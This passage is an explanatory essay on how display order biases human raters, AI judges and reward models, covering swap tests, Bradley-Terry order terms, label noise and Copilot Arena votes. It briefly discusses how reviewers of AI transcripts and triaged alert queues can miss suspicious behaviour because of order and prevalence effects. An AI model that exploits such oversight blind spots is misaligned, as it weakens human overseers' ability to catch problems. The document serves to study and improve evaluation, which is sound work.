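# How the order in which AI outputs are shown biases human raters and overseers

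## Why the order of display can change a judgement

People who train, test or supervise AI systems spend much of their time judging outputs, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers or deciding which automated warnings deserve a closer look. The order in which the outputs appear can change these judgements. A position effect occurs when someone judges the same item differently because of where it appears.

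*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes a case in which the language model GPT-4 compared an answer from the open model Vicuna-13B with a rival answer. GPT-4 first preferred the rival answer, but it picked Vicuna's when the same two answers were shown in the opposite order. It is easy to imagine a person doing the same. Suppose a rater compares two explanations of why the sky is blue, one slightly more complete and the other slightly easier to read. The readable one may seem thin after the complete one, but the complete one may seem long-winded if the readable one comes first. A dataset that includes only one of these verdicts would show a win, with no sign that the order affected it.

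### How people rate and oversee AI outputs

Raters often judge AI answers in pairs. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) describes how this works on Arena, a public website for comparing language models. A user sees two answers and can pick either one, declare a tie or call both bad, and the site names the models only after the vote. AI developers collect similar choices, called preference labels, to train a reward model. The reward model scores new answers, and those scores guide the training of a chatbot. If the order of the answers is random, a bias towards one side of the screen mostly adds noise to the labels. But if one kind of answer usually appears on the favoured side, the reward model can learn to score that kind too highly.

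Other work involves more than two items. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers scored five AI responses to a job task on a scale from 1 to 9. Search tools return ranked lists with the best guess on top. Reviewers also work through queues. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), for example, people read transcripts of AI assistants and judged whether the behaviour was suspicious. Monitoring software raises alerts, often after triage, which sorts cases by estimated urgency or risk before a person looks at them.

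Order can change which item a person prefers, how carefully the person examines an item, and how much evidence the person needs before raising a concern. These effects call for different measurements. Preferences can be measured by recording choices. For flagging, the usual measures are sensitivity, the share of real problems that a reviewer flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases that the reviewer leaves unflagged. A reviewer who starts to require more evidence loses sensitivity but gains specificity, while one who stops reading closely loses sensitivity without that gain.

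### What might cause it

The simplest explanation is that attention runs out. A code reviewer may read the first three files closely and skim the other seven, and eye-tracking shows that search users pay less attention to results further down the page. MIT Election Lab's *ballot order effects* describes a similar explanation proposed for elections, in which voters who know little about a race start at the top, search their memory for reasons to support each candidate, and tire before they reach the bottom.

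However, fatigue cannot explain much when there are only two items. The first option may simply be easier to pick. Taking the first acceptable option and looking no further is called satisficing, and a programmer does it when accepting the top suggestion because it is good enough. Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found that people were more likely to choose the first of two consumer goods even when the two appeared in quick succession. Coming first apparently does not just intensify what people already feel about an item, since the advantage held even when the first item was a criminal.

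People may also believe that the list is already ranked. A user who clicks the top search result is often making a sensible inference, since search engines try to put the best result there. Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025), in *Alphabet Soup*, argue that first place on a ballot signals rank if the list is ordered by seniority and strength if it is ordered by past performance, but adds only visibility if the order is random. People go wrong when they make the same inference from an order that carries no information.

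People remember the first and last items in a sequence better than the middle ones. A primacy effect is an advantage in attention, memory or choice for what a person sees first, and a recency effect is the same advantage for what they see last. *In the real world, people prefer their last whisky when tasting options* found that drinkers who tasted a long series favoured the final whisky. Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, simulated a chooser who compares each new option with the current favourite. A sizeable primacy effect appeared only when the sequence was fairly short or the chooser was very reluctant to drop the favourite.

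Order can also change a judgement through anchoring, where the first item sets the standard for the rest. A decent second answer looks weak after an excellent first one. In a longer sequence the standard can keep moving, which produces a carry-over effect where each item shifts the judgement of the next towards it (assimilation) or away from it (contrast). An annotator in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed that they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row, which is a contrast effect.

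The last proposed cause is a prevalence effect, a change in how readily a reviewer flags something, caused by how common real problems are in what the reviewer sees. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes an experiment in which people started calling purple dots blue once blue dots became rare. But rare targets typically make people flag less, according to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, and the direction can depend on whether people are told after each decision if it was right. *How one block of trials influences the next*, an online study of skin-lesion images, found that the effect can carry over. A block with few real cases, plus feedback, made people more reluctant to flag in the following block. This matters for sorted queues because putting the most likely problems first leaves a long stretch at the end in which problems are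 rare.

Several of these causes would give the first of two items the same advantage, so a simple comparison of pairs can measure the size of the effect but cannot show which cause produced it.

### Measuring a position effect

For an answer X and a given rival, the position effect is

P(X chosen when first) − P(X chosen when second).

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) also used an AI judge, which compared video edits by people with edits by an AI model. The judge chose the human edit 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% of the time when it came second, a difference of 35.4 percentage points. People would therefore have appeared to edit better than the model if their edits had always been shown first, and much worse if they had always been shown second.

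Many studies report a different number, the marginal share, which is the proportion of all verdicts that went to the item shown first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), for example, reports that its human raters leaned towards the second response by 5.1 points. If the rater has to pick a winner, X's rival wins from first place with probability 1 − P(X chosen when second). When both orders are equally common, the marginal share is therefore one half plus half the position effect. For a whole pool of raters, the marginal share gives the average effect, in which opposite biases can cancel out.

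Suppose two raters each judge ten pairs in both orders, which makes 20 verdicts per rater. Each has a firm favourite in four pairs. In the other six, one rater always takes the first answer and the other always takes the second. The last row of the table shows two raters who have a firm favourite in every pair.

| | First answer chosen | Average position effect | Pairs whose winner flips |
|---|---|---|---|
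| Rater who leans to the first | 16 of 20 | +60 points | 6 of 10 |
| Rater who leans to the second | 4 of 20 | −60 points | 6 of 10 |
| These two together | 20 of 40 | 0 | 12 of 20 |
| Two raters with no lean | 20 of 40 | 0 | 0 of 20 |

The two pools have the same even split, but in the first pool order decides most of the pairs. A swap test reveals the difference by showing the same pair in both orders and checking whether the same answer wins. A separate tally for each rater would also reveal it here, but could miss a rater who favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others, because those biases can cancel out.

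AI judges can show little overall lean toward the first answer and still change their verdicts when the order changes. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won most of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, a split too close to even for a statistical test to detect a lean. But 24 of the 29 questions showed a significant position effect when tested individually. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) likewise found only a modest average lean toward the first response, yet judges kept their verdict after a swap in just 64.8% of comparisons.

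Raters may also choose a different answer when the order is swapped because they are inconsistent. A rater who tosses a coin will flip in this way on half of all pairs, choosing the first answer shown both times in a quarter of them and the second both times in another quarter. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore compared each AI evaluator with a random baseline. Researchers can also check for inconsistency by repeating some pairs in the same order. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) did this with 493 requests to a model and got the same winner 98.6% of the time, so inconsistency can explain only a small part of the 8.8% and 8.5% of pairs that flipped in its two studies. The flip rates were nearly the same, but the average lean was 3.6 points towards the second item in one study and close to zero in the other.

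*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict more often when the two answers were closer in quality. Flip rates also depend on whether the judge can declare a tie. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) separates outright reversals from pairs that the judge called equal in only one order. When its four judges had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of pairs flipped.

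Position effects in human raters can be small, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for people. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large evaluation of AI answers in several languages, repeated a random 10% of its comparisons with the options reversed, and its human raters gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average.

The standard remedy is to randomise the order of the answers for each rater and item. This stops the effect from favouring any particular answer on average, but individual verdicts can still be biased. A rater who always picks the first answer will give every answer a win rate of 50%, which hides any real preference. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports an example in which the model Llama 3.1 70B chose between product descriptions. Its own description won 83% of the pairs that the model decided the same way in both orders, but only 63% of all pairs, because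 position decided 72% of them.

Analysts can also add an order term to a statistical model of the choices, a number that absorbs the advantage of a position. *LLMAdBench* (2026) does this for human votes on where advertisements should sit inside AI answers. Leaving out ties, the idea is

P(first answer wins) = v₁e^δ / (v₁e^δ + v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the strengths of the two answers and δ is the order term. If δ is zero, position has no effect. If δ is 0.4 and the answers are equally strong, the first wins about 60% of the time. A single δ for everybody has the same weakness as the marginal share, however: for the two leaning raters in the table it would come out at zero.

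### When the best item comes first

All of this assumes that an item's quality does not determine its place, but often it does. If the top item in a ranked list gets the most approval, the cause may be its position or its quality, and no amount of data from that fixed order will show which.

Xu and colleagues had this problem with GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The source file stores the correct answer in the first column, so participants always saw it as Option 1. They chose it about 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Knowledge presumably explains some of the difference and position may explain some, but the design cannot separate their effects. In *PerSo* (2026), human annotators mostly saw the correct answer second, so a preference for the second option partly reflects choosing the correct answer.

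Always showing the preferred reply first can make an AI evaluator look much more accurate than it is. The first test of an evaluator in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) used this fixed order. The evaluator had largely learned to favour the first reply, and its accuracy fell to 19.2% when the replies were swapped.

Mertens and colleagues collected 12,640 ratings with the AI responses in a fixed order, then switched to random order for another 48,205. They mainly wanted to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The estimated slope was −0.361 in the fixed-order data and −0.243 in the random-order data, but order may not explain the whole gap because the two sets were collected at different times. After they corrected the fixed-order ratings, the slope for the combined data was −0.263.

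The largest body of evidence from outside AI comes from elections. In some places, the law ties ballot position to party strength. In Arizona, for example, party performance decides the order (Fischer, 2026, *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections*). California has instead used a lottery since 1975. Before each election, officials draw the letters of the alphabet at random and sort candidates' names by that letter order.

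Freeder and colleagues used this lottery to study 29,076 local elections from 1995 to 2021. Candidates in first place averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%, but most of that gap arises because races have different numbers of candidates. If one race has two candidates and another has five, and every candidate within a race gets an equal share, first-place candidates average 35% and the rest average 26% without any position effect. Once Freeder and colleagues accounted for the number of candidates, first place added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's share of the vote and 4.7 to 5.8 points to the chance of winning. Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, estimate a 1.51-point gain in vote share from 23,000 elections, but they draw on the same state archive, so this is not independent confirmation. But MIT Election Lab also cites research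 on California's 1998 general election in which some candidates lost votes by appearing first.

The size of the effect varies in ways that hint at its causes. Firoozi and Carney found that being listed first gave almost no advantage in races for mayor but up to 4 points in obscure races such as those for public finance officers, which fits the idea that voters ration their attention. On lists of five or more names, the last candidate also gained, by about half as much as the first. First place was worth roughly three times as much to incumbents as to other candidates, as one would expect if many voters read down the list and stop at the first name that seems qualified. A belief that the order is a ranking is harder to rule out, because a voter who doesn't know that a lottery set the order may assume the top name is there for a reason.

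## Preference labels from two answers shown side by side

The preferences in NVIDIA's 2024 dataset *HelpSteer2-Preference* lean slightly towards the second of two answers. Annotators from Scale AI, a labelling company hired by NVIDIA, each read a prompt and two responses. They first scored each response separately for helpfulness and four other qualities, on a five-point scale. Then they compared the two on a six-step scale, from Response 1 being much better to Response 2 being much better. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both responses as invalid, and they had to write a reason for each choice.

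Scale AI gave each task to three to five annotators. NVIDIA kept the three verdicts closest together, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole step. It dropped the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart. Response 2 won 41.6% of the remaining tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the other 22% had a rounded average of zero.

Response 2 won 53.3% of the 7,118 tasks that had a winner, which is roughly 3,800 wins to roughly 3,300 for Response 1. If both responses were equally likely to win, chance would almost never produce a gap this large.

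Using several annotators does not remove order bias if they all see the answers in the same order. If each annotator independently picks the second of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a majority of three will pick it about 57.5% of the time, so voting makes the bias slightly worse.

### Recency or better answers?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* offers two possible explanations. Annotators may have favoured the response they read last because it made a stronger impression, which would be a recency effect. Or stronger models may have written more of the second responses, in which case the annotators were right to prefer them.

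The second explanation is plausible because the responses came from very different sources. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes the original dataset, which supplied the responses. They came from several generations of NVIDIA's own models, with between 8 and 340 billion parameters, the open model Mixtral, and human writers. The two responses to a prompt always came from different sources. A moderate imbalance in their order would be enough to produce the observed lean. If the stronger source wins 65% of the tasks that have a winner, it would need to be in second place about 61% of the time.

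The strength of the preferences gives some evidence for recency. Raters judged Response 2 slightly better in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 slightly better in 14.8%, which accounts for 3.7 points of Response 2's 5.1-point overall lead. Among the clearer wins, Response 2 led by only 23.1% to 21.7%. An order effect that mostly breaks near-ties would produce this pattern. If the second response had often come from a much stronger model, the clearer wins should favor it at least as much as the narrow ones do. But the pattern would also fit if the second response often came from a marginally better model, such as a newer version of the one that wrote the first.

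The separate helpfulness ratings also favored Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, compared with 33.9% for Response 1. Annotators scored the responses one at a time before making the final choice, so the lean toward Response 2 is unlikely to have arisen only at that choice. At first, this seems like good evidence that the second responses really were better.

However, the ratings were not independent of order. Wang and colleagues asked each annotator to rate the two responses one after the other, partly so that the scores would reflect the difference between them. An annotator who had just read Response 1 could therefore score Response 2 against it, which could introduce a recency or contrast effect. The same person then made the final choice and probably wanted it to match the scores. So we can tell from the ratings roughly when the lean arose, but not whether quality or order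 caused it.

A better test would compare the same two sources in both orders. Suppose one NVIDIA model beats Mixtral in 60% of tasks when its response comes second and in 54% when it comes first. The 6-point difference would be a position effect. Counting how often each source filled each slot would test the other explanation. Pairs with equal helpfulness scores would also be useful to examine, since annotators still agreed on a winner in 45.5% of them. If those winners tended to be in one position, that would suggest that order affected the final choice as well.

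### Other records of human choices

Other datasets don't consistently lean towards the second answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, annotators compared responses in seven languages and could declare a tie. When they picked a winner, they chose Response A in 58% to 64% of cases on every criterion except safety, where the direction varied by language. This lean is larger than NVIDIA's, and it goes the other way if Response A was the one annotators read first. Like NVIDIA's, it could reflect either a habit of choosing that slot or better responses in it. The totals cannot separate the two because each pair had one human annotator, who saw it in one order.

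An even split can also mislead. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) combined human choices from three sources, including Arena and PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. The researchers randomly reassigned the two slots after people had voted, and the preferred response was in the second slot almost exactly 50% of the time. That split is not evidence that the voters were unbiased, because the shuffle would have produced it even if every voter had always picked the answer on the left.

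In *PARIKSHA*, people kept more than 90% of their verdicts when the two answers were swapped, and their overall choices didn't lean towards either option. Some of the changed verdicts must be ordinary inconsistency, so order decided fewer than one in ten.

Human raters in *PARIKSHA* could also call a tie, and they often did. When both answers contained made-up information, they picked a winner in 53% of cases, compared with 87% for the AI judge. Raters who can call a tie have less need to choose based on position. NVIDIA's annotators did not have that option, so order may have influenced them more.

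### Are people less biased than AI judges?

*HelpSteer2-Preference* describes its 5.1-point lean as small compared with that of AI judges, for which it gives a range of 25% to 75%. Those numbers come from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which tested three models by showing them each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 favoured whichever answer came first for 30% of pairs and whichever came second for 5%. For Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, the figures were 75% and 0%. The range appears to come from subtracting the second figure from the first for each model, which gives 25 and 75 points.

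If so, the units are comparable. A judge that picks the first slot in both orders adds two verdicts to the first slot's total, while a consistent judge adds one to each slot. GPT-4's total across both orders would therefore lean towards the first answer by 25 points, while NVIDIA's leans towards the second by 5.1. In the swap test, 35% of GPT-4's verdicts changed when the order was reversed, but NVIDIA's data contain no equivalent figure for people.

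However, the AI judges compared two responses that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question, which even people sometimes found hard to tell apart, while NVIDIA's annotators compared responses from different sources. When GPT-4 judged GPT-3.5 against the much weaker LLaMA-13B, its position bias almost disappeared. The bias also varied by subject. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 86% of pairs about mathematics but only 36% of pairs about the humanities.

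The table compares these results with swap tests of newer models in *PRIMEAPE*, where judges could also declare a tie. The last four rows are averages over the languages and criteria in *PRIMEAPE*.

| Judge | Answers compared | First slot won in both orders | Second slot won in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | Two by GPT-3.5 | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | Two by GPT-3.5 | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B | 1.2% | 0.0% |
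| Qwen2.5-7B | Mixed pairs of models | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mixed pairs of models | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mixed pairs of models | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | Mixed pairs of models | 1.0% | 6.1% |

The stronger models from 2025 favor one position only slightly here, in the same range as NVIDIA's annotators, but a judge that often calls a tie has fewer chances to show a lean. Wedgwood and colleagues made three models choose the better response in each of 27,734 pairs, shown in random order, on questions without an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 61.2% of the time. GPT-5.1's figure is almost identical to the 53.3% in NVIDIA's data, although some of NVIDIA's lean may come from better responses in that position.

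Position bias can distort measurements of how often AI labels agree with human ones. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested AI annotators on three sets of human preferences. The annotators agreed with the human choice 63.0% of the time when the human-preferred response came first and 69.3% when it came second.

An apparent preference for the first or second answer can also come from the answers' labels. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* reports that when the two assistants were renamed in the instructions, Claude-v1 went from very strongly favouring the first answer to moderately favouring the second. It had mainly been favouring the name "Assistant A". Human annotators usually see labels such as A and B too, so separating the two effects requires varying labels and positions independently.

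The fairest comparison would give people and AI judges the same pairs in both orders. *PARIKSHA* did this, and its AI judge was also more than 90% consistent on average. This result covers only one judge and one set of answers, but it doesn't support the idea that people are generally much less sensitive to order than AI judges. The large gap that NVIDIA cites is probably due largely to older AI judges and closely matched answers.

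### What a reward model learns from the labels

The standard reward model never sees which answer came first. It reads a prompt and one response and gives the response a score r. Training adjusts the scores so that the preferred response in each pair scores higher than the rejected one. In the usual version, called a Bradley–Terry model, the scores imply that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

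The model should learn a gap of about 0.85 between the scores of A and B if A beats B about 70% of the time, and a gap of zero if they win equally often.

The effect of order on these scores depends on whether position is related to content. The table shows how often A would win if the order term δ were 0.4, as in the earlier example. NVIDIA's lean would correspond to a δ of about 0.13 if order were its only cause and the answers were evenly matched.

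| A's win rate without an order effect | Random order | A always in the favoured slot | B always in the favoured slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 55% | 55% | 65% | 45% |
| 70% | 69% | 78% | 61% |

When the order is random, the learned gap between good and bad answers shrinks a little, but the better answer still scores higher. If answer B always appears in the position raters favour, it scores higher than answer A even when it is slightly worse. More labels collected this way would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

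The reward model isn't given each answer's slot as input, so it can learn the annotators' bias towards a slot only through features of the text that correlate with the slot. Suppose a company compares its old chatbot with its new one and always shows the new one's answer second. If the new chatbot uses more headings and annotators favour the second slot, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to any response with headings, whichever chatbot wrote it.

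Reward models respond to the styles of particular language models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured how typical 4,800 responses were of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated these measurements with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. Some of this could be legitimate, because a model with a recognisable style may also write better answers. Fein and colleagues did not study the order in which annotators saw the responses, so it is an inference that reward models learn to favour a style because answers in that style appeared in the favoured position.

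NVIDIA's annotators may have leaned toward the second answer because stronger models often appeared there, or because they had an order bias. If stronger models often came second and annotators had no order bias, the labels are correct. If annotators had an order bias but each model appeared equally often in both positions, the labels are somewhat noisy. The labels would falsely favor certain models only if annotators had an order bias and some models appeared more often in one position.

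### How much noise is harmful?

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in a public dataset from Anthropic and trained two small reward models on the result. Reversing a random 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, halving when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one.

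The lean in NVIDIA's data is well below this level. The totals would be equal if about 230 of the 7,118 labels, or roughly 3%, favored Response 1 instead of Response 2. Order may have decided more tasks than that, since biases toward Response 1 and Response 2 cancel out in the totals. NVIDIA also excluded tasks whose ratings averaged zero from training, and these probably include many of the close calls where order matters most.

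But errors in close calls do more damage than random errors. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels where the two responses had the most similar scores, the smaller reward model's ranking flipped on 40% of test pairs. Reversing a random 30% of labels flipped only about 20%. Wu's test is harsher than a realistic order effect, which would push some close calls the wrong way and others the right way. Still, accuracy figures based on random errors may understate the harm from a bias that acts mainly on close calls.

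Noisy labels can also leave a reward model biased. After Wu reversed half of the labels, which removes all information about what people preferred, the model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the response. Wu then used this damaged model to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each prompt. A model trained on clean labels scored those picks no higher than random ones, but the damaged model's own scores kept rising as the number of responses increased. A developer who watched only those scores would think that training was going well.

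Some reward models read both responses together, and these can learn an order bias directly. *HelpSteer2-Preference* describes one that writes a comparison and then names the better response. Training it on every pair in both orders raised its score on a standard test from 86.8 to 88.1. The researchers think the extra copies helped by reducing position bias. But the copies also doubled the training data, and giving the model up to three written reasons per pair instead of one raised the score even more, from 86.1 to 88.1. The improvement from using both orders could therefore come partly from having more examples.

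### How firm are the preferences?

So far I have treated a label as a real preference with some bias added, but annotators may not hold firm preferences at all.

Wu tested this with an experiment on choice blindness, people's failure to notice that their choice has been swapped for the option they rejected. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After half of the choices, a new page asked them to explain their choice. The page usually showed the response they had chosen, but four times per person, 200 in all, it showed the rejected response under a heading that said they had selected it.

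Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of the 200 trials (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants never did. In one trial about why Lucifer is called the morning star, a participant chose the answer that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer as specific and accurate.

The 91% figure is not a measure of how many preferences were empty. In 34.5% of the trials, the written reason still matched the response the participant had originally chosen. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked, and may not have read the new page closely. The reason matched the exchanged response in 21% of trials and was too vague to match either in another 35.5%. Some participants may also have noticed the exchange and said nothing, since nine people who never objected during the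 task described it in a questionnaire afterwards.

The set-up also made the swap hard to notice. The responses were short and unfamiliar, and the second page did not show them side by side or say which had been A or B. In ordinary labelling, nobody swaps the answers, and the company records the choice before asking for a reason. So the experiment shows that people can lose track of a choice soon after making it, but not that they would choose differently if asked again. *PARIKSHA*'s repeated comparisons are better evidence on that question, and most of those verdicts stayed the same.

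Wu's participants also agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. NVIDIA's annotators agreed more, but their agreement before filtering was moderate, at 0.489 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement suggests that something like order could change which answer people choose in many pairs. It does not prove that their preferences are weak, since people may disagree because they have different tastes.

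Asking annotators for their reasons is unlikely to reveal an order effect. Wu cites a 1977 experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to compare four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but they explained their choices by describing differences in the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. NVIDIA's annotators could likewise have written sensible reasons for choices that order had influenced.

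*Position: Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* argues that developers who use these labels for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) should check what a label measures before combining it with others. It separates genuine preferences from answers given without any real opinion, preferences constructed on the spot, and artefacts of how the question was asked. Repeated comparisons can help to tell these apart. If a person's verdict changes even when the order stays the same, they may have no real opinion about the pair. If the verdict is stable in each order but changes when the answers are swapped, it probably depends on the order. NVIDIA ruled out ties to make annotators look harder for small differences, but this also forces people with no opinion to choose one answer.

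## Developers choosing between two code completions

Position can matter far more when people choose quickly in the middle of other work. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the same name for the code editor Visual Studio Code, which suggests code as a developer types. Tools such as GitHub Copilot usually show one completion at a time, in grey text at the cursor. The extension shows two, written by different language models, one above the other. Pressing Tab inserts the top one and pressing Shift+Tab inserts the bottom one. A developer who wants neither keeps typing.

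Copilot Arena shows developers two code completions, one above the other, and counts the one they accept as a vote for the model that wrote it. It randomizes which model's completion goes on top, shows the pair only when both are ready, and names the models only after the vote. Over three months, it collected 11,604 votes from 1,642 users on ten models.

The top completion won 86% of the votes, 72 points more than the bottom one. Differences in quality can't have caused this lead, because every model had the same chance of appearing on top. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the second answer led by only 5.1 points, and that lead could have come from better answers being placed second.

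In an earlier count by Arena, which hosts the leaderboard, developers chose the top completion in 82% of about 10,000 votes. Even if the top completion had won every later vote, its share would have risen only to about 84.5%, below the later figure of 86%, so the two counts must cover somewhat different data.

### Why the top completion wins

The simplest explanation for users favoring the top completion is that they accept it with Tab, a single key that also accepts the only suggestion in other tools. To find out whether users were pressing Tab by reflex, Chi and colleagues looked at how long they took to choose. The median was 6 seconds for the top completion and 9 seconds for the bottom one. They conclude from this that users were not choosing the top one automatically.

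Most votes probably took too long to be pure reflex. But developers could still choose the easier key after some thought, since someone who reads both completions and sees no important difference has no reason to press two keys instead of one, and Copilot Arena has no button for a tie. And 6 seconds is long enough to read the top completion and ignore the other, so the times aren't evidence that developers compared the two.

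Chi and colleagues also measured how similar the two completions were, based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. Developers who chose the bottom completion took longer when the two were more alike, as expected if they were looking for the difference. Similarity did not slow developers who chose the top completion. Many of them probably did not compare the two, although some may have noticed at a glance that they were nearly the same and pressed the easier key.

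In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot. When the programmers already knew what they wanted to write, they checked whether the suggestion matched the code they had in mind and accepted it if it did. This fits satisficing, where people stop at the first acceptable option. Someone working this way has little reason to read a second completion.

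Suppose developers satisfice, taking the first acceptable completion they find, and each completion is acceptable with probability a. The top completion then gets 1/(2 − a) of the votes, which comes to 86% if a is about 84%. An 84% chance of being acceptable seems too high, because most suggestions lead to no vote. But developers who reject the top completion may keep typing without reading the bottom one, and those cases never enter the data. With only 30% of completions acceptable, the top one would still get 86% of the votes if about 23% of the developers who reject it read the bottom one.

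Developers may also believe the tool has ranked its suggestions. Barke and colleagues saw signs of this when programmers opened a separate pane listing up to ten suggestions. One participant thought the top suggestion must be the closest to what they wanted. Another read the first suggestion closely, then skimmed the rest for similar ones without its mistakes.

This is weak evidence about Copilot Arena's users, as it comes from two people using a longer list in a different tool. Copilot Arena's users had also installed a program for comparing models, so they had less reason to expect the completions to be ranked. But the user instructions that Chi and colleagues reprint do not mention the random order, and people may have brought habits from other tools.

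Of the three explanations, satisficing, helped by the easier key, seems the best because it fits both the decision times and the similarity result. An experiment could test this by swapping the two keys for some users and telling others that the order is random. Copilot Arena's editing feature offers another comparison. According to a later post by Arena, developers highlight some code, ask for a change and choose between two versions in left and right panels. They have asked for the suggestions and stopped to look at them, so a much smaller preference for one side would suggest that the stacked layout, the Tab key or the interruption causes most of the effect.

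### What random order repairs

Showing the two completions in random order stops the top position from favouring any one model. But votes from developers who didn't consider the code still count, and they dilute the votes from developers who did.

The following example is an illustration and does not come from Chi and colleagues. Suppose that 72% of votes go to the top completion because the voter never reads the other one, and the remaining 28% follow merit. The top completion gets the 72% plus half of the 28%, which makes 86%. Now suppose that people who read both completions prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40. With random order, A's share of all votes is

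0.72 × 0.5 + 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.528.

A 60:40 preference therefore appears as 52.8:47.2. A is still ahead, but its margin over an even split has shrunk from 10 points to 2.8. Detecting the smaller margin takes about 13 times as many votes, because the number needed grows with the square of the shrinkage, (10/2.8)². A 95% confidence interval that just excludes a tie would typically require about 90 careful votes or 1,200 diluted ones.

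Copilot Arena's ten models form 45 pairs, so its 11,604 votes average about 260 per pair. AIhub's *Copilot Arena* (2025) reports more than 25,000 votes by April 2025, which would still average under 600 across the same 45 pairs. The leaderboard can rank two models with fewer direct votes between them because it also uses their results against other models.

Random order balances the slots only on average, so chance can also skew the result. If A is on top in 55 of 100 votes, its win rate rises by 3.6 points, which is more than its real margin. An analyst can remove the effect of this imbalance by calculating A's win rate separately for each slot and averaging the two. In this example, that cuts the number of votes needed from about 1,200 to about 590.

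Votes from people who didn't read both completions also shrink the measured differences between kinds of work. Chi and colleagues found that 31% of model pairs had win rates that differed by more than 16.6 points between web development tasks and algorithm problems. If only 28% of votes carried any information, a 16.6-point difference overall would require a 59-point difference among the people who read both completions. That seems unlikely for nearly a third of pairs, so either small samples produced many of these differences, or more than 28% of votes depended on the code.

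Copilot Arena's overall ranking does contain a real signal. It had a correlation of 0.62 with the ranking for coding questions on Chatbot Arena, where people compare whole chat answers, but at most 0.10 with the rankings from standard coding tests. Chi and colleagues attribute the low correlation with those tests to Copilot Arena's more realistic tasks. Noise from position would lower both correlations, so it can't explain why one is so much higher than the other.

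### Adding an order term

The dilution example assumes that most voters ignore the bottom completion. An alternative is that everyone considers both but gives the top one a head start. In the Bradley–Terry model, the order term δ represents this head start:

log-odds that the top completion wins = strength of top − strength of bottom + δ.

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so zero means an even contest. Davidson and Beaver proposed this extension in 1977. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives two typical uses: taste tests, where people may prefer a sample because they tried it first, and sport, where a team is more likely to win at home. The model is still in use, and *DIAL* (2026) cites it in work on removing order effects from AI judges' choices.

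If raters choose the top one of two equally good completions 86% of the time, then δ = ln(0.86/0.14) = 1.815, so being on top multiplies a completion's odds by about six. A 60:40 preference for completion A corresponds to a strength difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. When A is on top, its log-odds are 0.405 + 1.815 = 2.220, and it wins 90.2% of the time. When A is on the bottom, its log-odds are 0.405 − 1.815 = −1.410, and it wins 19.6% of the time. A's average win rate across the two positions is 54.9%, compared with 52.8% in the dilution example.

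The two accounts give different results because they differ in how much quality can help the bottom completion. If 72% of voters skip it, even a perfect completion can win at most 28% of the votes from that position. If the top completion just has a head start, a good enough completion can overcome it. The table shows how the gap between the two accounts grows as A gets better.

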